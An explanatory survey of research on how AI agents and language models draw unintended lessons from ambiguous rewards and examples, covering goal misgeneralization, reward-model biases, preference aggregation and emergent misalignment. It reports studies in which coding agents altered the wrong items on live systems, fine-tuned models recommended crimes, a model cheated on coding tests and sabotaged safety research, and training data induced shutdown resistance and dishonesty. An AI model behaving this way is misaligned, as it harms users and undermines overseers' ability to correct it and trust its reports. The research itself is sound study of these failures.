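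A wrong guess matters more when an agent can change live systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests. Some named the exact item to delete or change, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that fit several items. In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and model. Vague targets caused most of the wrong choices. The agents were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or production systems, although they should be more inclined to ask when a mistake would do more harm. They ran without step-by-step approval, so the rates don't apply to closely supervised use.

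Sometimes a prompt leaves out a requirement because the user doesn't know about it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a retry. The payment records show that most timed-out orders have already gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent can find out only by reading the records. On 64 tasks of this type, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the instruction contained every requirement. The drop for GPT-5.6-Sol was 53 points. Models did better when told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when told to follow it literally, but they still solved fewer tasks than with complete instructions.

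## What does an agent learn when its reward fits more than one goal?

When several goals would earn high reward in training, an agent tends to learn the easiest one, which may not be the one its trainers intended. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions followed by more total reward become more likely. Rewards can fit several goals for the same reason labels can fit several rules.

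### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Level layouts varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Getting the coin and running to the end therefore earned the same reward.

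When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They distinguish this from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one because it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

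Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. Even without such levels, the agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on them.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere; otherwise it may just memorise sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy goal that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on the agent's inductive bias. The agent is more likely to learn a proxy if it uses more available features or provides more frequent feedback.

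Another of their games shows the effect of frequent feedback. The agent collected keys and used up one to open each chest, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

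A single agent can contain two different proxies. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

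### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such choices on a larger scale, with 108 agents trained to reach one or two objects in sequence and 276 test environments, each containing a different pair of objects. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, so agents don't favour the same feature in every environment.

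The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, a single score for each object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often. Goals from early training also persisted after agents trained on a new goal.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a target. If all features are equally easy to learn and each object has two, both of the goal's features gain

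(T − V) / 2

where T is the target and V is the object's value before training. With a target of 6, training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 3 each. A red diamond is then already worth 3, so further training on red diamonds adds only 1.5 to "red" and 1.5 to "diamond". The agent now values a red diamond at 6 and a red cross at 7.5, so it would prefer its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

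In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training, though a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well. The experiments used one type of network in one kind of maze, and each agent had a single random seed.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so rare levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy have little effect on what the agent learns, like rare exceptions in supervised learning. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training that can stop once a policy's average score is within a set margin of the best possible. They prove that, when scores range from 0 to 1, training can return a policy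 that pursues the proxy everywhere if this margin is at least as large as the share of separating levels.

Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π on level θ. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Part of the training program, called the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum falls at most ε short of the best possible score on any mix of levels.

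Unlike group DRO, minimax regret needs no group labels, but it does need a correct reward on the levels that separate the goals.

In practice the adversary cannot search every level. One method, PLR⊥, samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it has kept. To estimate regret, both methods need the best possible score on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues either estimated this as the highest score the agent had reached on the level or calculated it exactly with a separate algorithm.

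They tested the methods in three grid worlds, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10:

| World | Proxy goal | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the corner | needed about 10% separating levels | every version worked at 1%, some below |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the dish | worked from about 1% | worked at lower shares |
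| Keys and chests | collect keys | needed about 10% | worked at lower shares with exact best scores; ACCEL with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training |

ACCEL with exact best scores was robust in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. But exact best scores are rarely available outside toy problems. In the keys-and-chests world, an agent seldom does well by chance on levels with many keys and few chests, so its highest score so far is far below the best possible score. The estimated regret is then too small, and the adversary passes over these levels.

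Regret-based training also failed when levels that separated the goals were too rare for the adversary to find. If there were none, ACCEL could succeed only when its changes to levels could create them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, training can return a highly capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

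A language model can sometimes suggest the missing levels. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, then paused training and asked GPT-4 Turbo what might go wrong. In 80 per cent of queries, the response included the problem that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from its location. They then used GPT-4 to compare the agent's routes in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and the agent finished training in the original mazes on a reward learned from those comparisons. Performance improved in seven of ten settings, but not when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place, presumably because the new reward could never penalise running to the corner in those mazes.

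### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Trainers who cannot write down a reward may try to infer one from an expert's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose an agent can leave a building by the exit, or walk through a hall to a coin. Future rewards count for half as much with each step, so the discount factor γ is 0.5. Both of these reward functions give every route the same total:

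| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Start to exit | 1 | 1 |
| Start to hall | 0 | 4 |
| Hall to coin | 10 | 2 |
| Hall to start | 0 | −8 |

Going to the coin is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 under reward A and 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 under reward B. Under B the agent seems to be rewarded mostly for entering the hall, but going back gives a reward of −8, so it can't gain by walking in and out.

This is an example of potential shaping, which changes a reward R into

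R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the situation that is zero where an episode ends. In the example, Φ is 8 in the hall and zero everywhere else. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so a trainer who only wants a good policy can use either reward.

Other ambiguities can cause trouble when the environment changes. If the expert always takes the best route, the trip to the coin shows only that the coin is worth more than 2. Adding a second hall would put the coin one step farther away, and the trip would then be worthwhile only if the coin were worth more than 4. The original behaviour doesn't show whether it is.

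Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even with unlimited examples. Some of their results assume that people make mistakes more often when the options are close in value. For comparisons, they use the formula

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

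where r is the total reward of each option.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour of an expert who errs more when options are close | potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with such errors | potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for moves that can never be reached |
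| Comparisons of all possible parts of episodes, with such errors | only rewards for impossible moves |

Mistakes are useful here because their frequency shows how far apart two options are. Error-free comparisons show only which option is better.

How reward is divided among outcomes matters if the environment changes. Suppose a door leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the left room and 0 for the right makes the door worth 5, and so does the reverse. If the door later leads to the left room nine times in ten, it is worth 9 under one reward and 1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on where an action leads, this kind of ambiguity can leave the action's value completely unconstrained wherever its consequences have changed. They suggest collecting data from several environments to narrow down the possible rewards.

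Similar limits hold under other assumptions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, if a policy includes some randomness, one can assign any long-term value to each situation and still find a reward that explains the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous situations and actions.

### What reward models learn from human preferences

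The reward models used to train language models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so this ambiguity is harmless. Ambiguity is harmful when preferred answers also tend to be longer, better formatted or more agreeable, because the reward model can learn to score those traits instead of quality.

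*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found such patterns in a widely used set of comparisons. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. To measure the effect on reward models, the researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each pair of answers, they compared the models' choices with those of three people.

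On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs. Disagreement was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness but only about 15 per cent for lists, which people liked too. Each feature had only 100 pairs, so the individual rates are rough.

Newer reward models still have these problems, sometimes in reverse. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench2. For each maths question, the models scored an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, penalised padding so much that they more often preferred the incorrect answer.

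Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, even though the test included only questions they judged correctly without the suggestion. One model favoured 99.6 per cent of users' correct suggestions and 58 per cent of their wrong ones.

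Fein and colleagues could reduce some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over answers with and without a feature, such as padding, and used the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity h for each new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward on new prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The method also reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

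Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected, which moderately reduced average disagreement with people, from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

Another approach builds the reward from named behaviours, so developers can inspect the weight on each. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted such a reward to preferences from Google's Gemma model, which judged answers by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy made the trained model less sensitive to users' opinions. The approach works only for behaviours that someone has thought to name.

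### When fixing one bias strengthens another

Reducing a reward model's reliance on one feature can push the language model towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a penalty on long answers, using four random seeds for each setting:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
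| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already score low. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which might explain some of the lost trivia accuracy. But the model trained without the penalty had the same confidence and trivia accuracy as before training, so the penalty caused the change, whatever the mechanism.

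Developers often check a correction to a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The language model trained on the corrected reward may write answers unlike any in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising answers against the corrected reward, then measuring their quality and other features such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all the evidence needed to show that a correction had succeeded.

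### When raters want different things

Reward models usually learn from many people's comparisons at once. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other topics to Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

Suppose 80 per cent of the students using the system have high incomes and the rest have low incomes. Information about grants is worth 10 to each low-income student and nothing to the others, while general advice is worth 1 to each high-income student and nothing to the others. The grant information has the higher average value, 2 against 0.8. But comparisons record only which answer each student prefers, so general advice wins 80 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward.

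Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
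|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward although most raters prefer A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. The majority could change the result by pretending to rank C above B, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent and put A first. Raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If every rater prefers one answer to another, though, the pooled ranking keeps that order.

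A reward model's scores may not show where annotators disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed over which was better as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Ranking answers by a cautious estimate from each range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training).

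A range of scores shows that raters disagree, but not whose preference applies to a particular user. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes giving the reward model the missing context. If the college chatbot's reward model received a student's income, for example, it could score information about Pell Grants highly for the students who need it.

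## Why does narrow fine-tuning sometimes change a language model's behaviour broadly?

Examples of a narrow task also fit much broader rules, and a language model sometimes learns one of those instead. Suppose every fine-tuning example shows an assistant answering a programming request with insecure code. The examples fit the rules "write insecure code" and "be harmful" equally well, because none of them shows what the assistant should do when the subject isn't code.

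### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

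How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent for eight selected questions and 6 per cent for 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards to show interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

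Two controls help identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so programming examples alone are not enough. In the more decisive control, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it as material for a security class, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The assistant was now helping a teacher instead of slipping security holes into an unsuspecting programmer's project, so the examples still fit "write insecure code" but fit "be harmful" poorly.

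Not all models behave like GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds, and those two models have more than 200 billion parameters. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions of the insecure code. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the ordinary version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the security-class version, so the decisive control did not reduce misalignment at that size.

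Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested actions such as robbing a bank. Mixing in correct examples gave only limited protection. Some misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, though with code it appeared only when 75 per cent of the examples were bad.

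### Old names for birds

The broad rule need not be harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a model they had fine-tuned only to give outdated names for bird species. On unrelated subjects, it answered as if it were in the 19th century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

These examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer like someone in the 19th century", since a speaker from that century would use the old names without a special rule about birds. The result is hard to explain as damage to the model's safety training, which has little to do with the century its answers reflect.

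### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), asked whether a model could learn only the narrow rule. When they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice in the ordinary way, the models became broadly misaligned. They then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains, so that training minimised

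L(θ) + λ × average of D(p₀, p_θ) over prompts from other domains

Here L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the medical examples, D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities p_θ are from the original model's, p₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, models learned to give bad medical advice while answering other questions much as before, so the narrow solution exists even though ordinary training doesn't find it.

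Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in two ways:

- Efficiency is how low the training loss is for a given parameter norm, which is the overall size of the change to the model's weights. They scaled the narrow and broad changes to the same norm and compared the losses. The broad solution had the lower loss.
- Stability is how well a solution withstands disturbance. They added random noise to each change and measured how much the training loss rose. It rose less for the broad solution.

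When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards the broad solution.

A toy calculation shows how all three results could arise. Suppose two internal signals affect how likely a model is to give harmful advice. One signal has the value 1 for every question. The other depends on the topic, but weakly: it is 0.2 for medical questions and −0.2 for all others. Fine-tuning changes the weights on the two signals by a and b, and it has to raise the harmful tendency on medical questions by 1, so a + 0.2b = 1. Many pairs satisfy this equation, including these two:

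| | a | b | Norm, √(a² + b²) | Effect on medical questions | Effect on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible change | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Narrow change | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.55 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow change must be 2.6 times as large because it relies on amplifying the weak topic signal. Noise proportional to the weights would also disturb it 2.6 times as much. If training continued without the penalty, each step would change *a* five times as fast as *b*, so the harmful tendency would rise almost as quickly on other questions as on medical ones. Training favours the broad rule here because its signal is more available, which is also why networks favour the larger of two shapes.

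*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a narrow solution without a penalty. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No run was substantially better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, though changing the learning rate explores only a small part of what training could do.

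Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that, on average, models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task before they became measurably misaligned. This timing is harder to explain if the broad rule is easier, because one might then expect it to appear first. But efficiency is a property of finished solutions, not of the order in which a model learns them, and a tendency towards misalignment could grow for some time while still too weak to show up in sampled answers.

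Nadaf offers some support for that second possibility. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones, and its effect was slightly larger than that of a first step on the security-class version. But a first step on harmless chat data had an even larger effect, so most of this early shift has nothing to do with harmful examples.

### Characters learned in pretraining

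Efficiency doesn't explain why a model has a strong signal for harmfulness. One proposed source is the pretraining text, which contains the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters. To predict such text well, a model has to learn which traits go together. According to Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's representation of a character, or persona, who would give such advice, because that makes the training answers more probable. The character's other traits then appear as well.

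Anthropic's *The persona selection model* applies this idea to a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then sabotaged safety research. On this account, training had taught the model that the assistant was the sort of character who cheats. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, much as it had with insecure code when the prompts requested that code for a security class.

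Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and trained it on the model's activity on pretraining text. Of its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They then added each feature to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted the most effective ones from the fine-tuned models' activity.

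The feature with the strongest effect was called the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models to varying degrees. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one. The features were chosen partly for their power to cause misalignment, so it is more surprising that the strongest one was linked to a type of character than that some of them caused misalignment.

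Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and used the differences in its internal activity to define a small set of persona-related directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona-related directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

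However, the removal also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in the training examples. It may have blocked the narrow lesson as well as the broad one, in which case it doesn't show how the narrow lesson leads to the broad one.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tests the role of earlier associations more directly. It reports that when a model first trains on documents that give a character two behaviours, later fine-tuning on one behaviour can bring out the other. The researchers created the association, so they knew it existed before fine-tuning began.

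The efficiency and persona explanations are compatible. A persona could be the strong signal that makes the broad solution efficient.

### Evidence against a single evil persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the change in a fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on that prompt and its average activity on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character, because that change should appear on every topic.

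Misaligned answers were also 52.5 per cent less common, on average, when the same training content was written as code instead of advice or conversation. Li and colleagues extracted a direction of internal activity associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model then gave misaligned answers 15.3 per cent of the time, up from 4.5 per cent. Removing its own direction instead lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent, so the two models had become misaligned through different internal changes.

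Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from playing a character. When they simply instructed four models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so distance mattered in some models, though in opposite directions. The results are stronger evidence against a uniform switch to one evil persona than against several personas that different questions bring out to different degrees.

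Harmless falsehoods can have a similar effect. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on incorrect answers to maths problems. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent when the errors were mild to over 60 per cent when they were extreme. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest the cause is a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true.

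In one experiment, researchers trained a model on false versions of 12 facts, using two kinds of dataset. One was written by a model told to assert the falsehood, and the other described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The coherent-world dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Persona vectors, which measure traits such as dishonesty in a model's internal activity, gave the two datasets similar scores and could not predict which would cause more misalignment. This counts against a possible persona explanation of the result, that a model trained to assert what it represents as false learns to be a liar.

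*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente) proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, rather than selecting a new character.

### Parts of the input that every conversation shares

A behaviour could also spread because training ties it to something that appears in every conversation. Chat models receive each request inside a fixed template, which includes a few tokens that mark where the assistant's answer begins. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the role of these tokens by fine-tuning 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and exploiting flaws in coding tests. They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. Some behaviours then spread to other system prompts, while others stayed with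 the one used in training.

Zhao and colleagues tested which part of the input carried a behaviour by replacing the fine-tuned model's internal activity at chosen tokens with the original model's. In models where the behaviour had spread, doing this at the tokens shared across prompts tended to remove more of it than doing so at the system prompt. The reverse tended to hold in models where the behaviour had stayed narrow. They interpret the shared tokens as carrying a default persona that influences the model in every context.

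Penalising changes to the model's responses outside the training context could confine the behaviour to that context. In a reinforcement-learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, such a penalty reduced the rate at which the model exploited coding tests from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested. Soligo and colleagues used a similar penalty, but they studied how behaviour spreads from medicine to other subjects, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured how it spreads between system prompts. Their mechanism may explain only part of emergent misalignment.

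### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about what should happen when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and stability | measure both solutions for many datasets | models learn the broad rule even where the narrow one is more efficient and stable |
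| Persona from pretraining | change which traits occur together in earlier training text | the same fine-tuning brings out the same traits as before |
| Distance from training data | change what the examples imply about the assistant, keeping the distance the same | the amount of misalignment changes |
| Shared template tokens | restore the original activity at those tokens during unrelated questions | the misalignment remains |
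| Persona collapse | ask the fine-tuned model to play many characters | the characters remain distinct and consistent |

The security-class control comes close to the third test because it kept the answers the same and changed only the reason for the request. Its result in GPT-4o favours an explanation based on what the examples imply about the assistant. However, giving a different reason also changed the requests, so the distance may have changed too, and Nadaf's smaller model did not show the difference.

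### Can these explanations predict new cases?

Most of these explanations came after the results they explain. Soligo and colleagues report that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered before the results were known. The persona explanation is especially easy to fit to results afterwards. Old bird names could suggest a person from the 19th century or a modern collector of antique books, and researchers can't yet use the explanation to predict which character a model will adopt.

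Some narrower predictions have worked. Li and colleagues calculated their distances from the model before harmful fine-tuning, so the distances can help predict which questions the fine-tuning will affect. They cannot be used to predict what kind of behaviour a new dataset will produce.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predicted how far a known behaviour would spread. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured the same behaviour in others. The two rates approximately followed

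Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. The constants α and β depend on the pair of domains. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would do so for 16 per cent of questions in the other domain. At 90 per cent on medical questions, the second rate would be 36 per cent.

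Mukherjee and colleagues also predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four. The median R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, barely changed the slope β for unsafe answers. Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three. When the behaviour spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, for example, the slopes were 0.37 and 0.63 respectively. Researchers still have to know which behaviour to measure and fine-tune some models before they can fit the line.

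Predicting an unknown side effect is harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. When asked to identify a behaviour that the data would cause, on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials and a leading language model in 86 per cent. Guessing would be right in 50 per cent.

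The language model's score shows that the data contain usable clues, even if no current theory explains them. But naming a side effect without being given any options is harder than answering a question where a guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Anthropic faced this harder problem with Claude Opus 4.7. Ye and colleagues report that training on a business-skills dataset made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after deployment.

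## Can developers control which lesson a language model draws from ambiguous examples?

Developers can sometimes control the lesson by changing what a model learns before it sees the examples, or by changing the instructions that accompany them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect of earlier training. They took two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different earlier training and fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, one copy preferred affordable things in general, including in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

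The two copies had trained on different documents before the cheese conversations, in a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that developers call midtraining. One set of documents explained the cheese preferences as part of a preference for affordable, accessible things, and the other as part of a liking for American culture. The conversations fit both explanations, and they also fit a model that prefers these cheeses and has no broader preference.

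### Why the earlier documents matter

Bayes' rule shows why the documents could have such a large effect. A learner that follows the rule starts with a prior probability P(L) for each possible lesson L and updates it after seeing data D:

P(L | D) = P(D | L) P(L) / Σ P(D | L′) P(L′)

The sum is over all the lessons the learner considers. If three lessons make the cheese answers equally likely, P(D | L) is the same for all three and cancels out when we compare them. Seeing more cheese examples doesn't change their relative probabilities, so the prior determines which of the three is most probable.

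The table uses invented priors for the two copies. For simplicity, the cheese examples are impossible under the first lesson and equally likely under the other three.

| Lesson | Prior after affordability documents | Posterior after cheese examples | Prior after America documents | Posterior after cheese examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular preferences | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Prefer affordable things | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
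| Prefer American things | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Prefer these cheeses only | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

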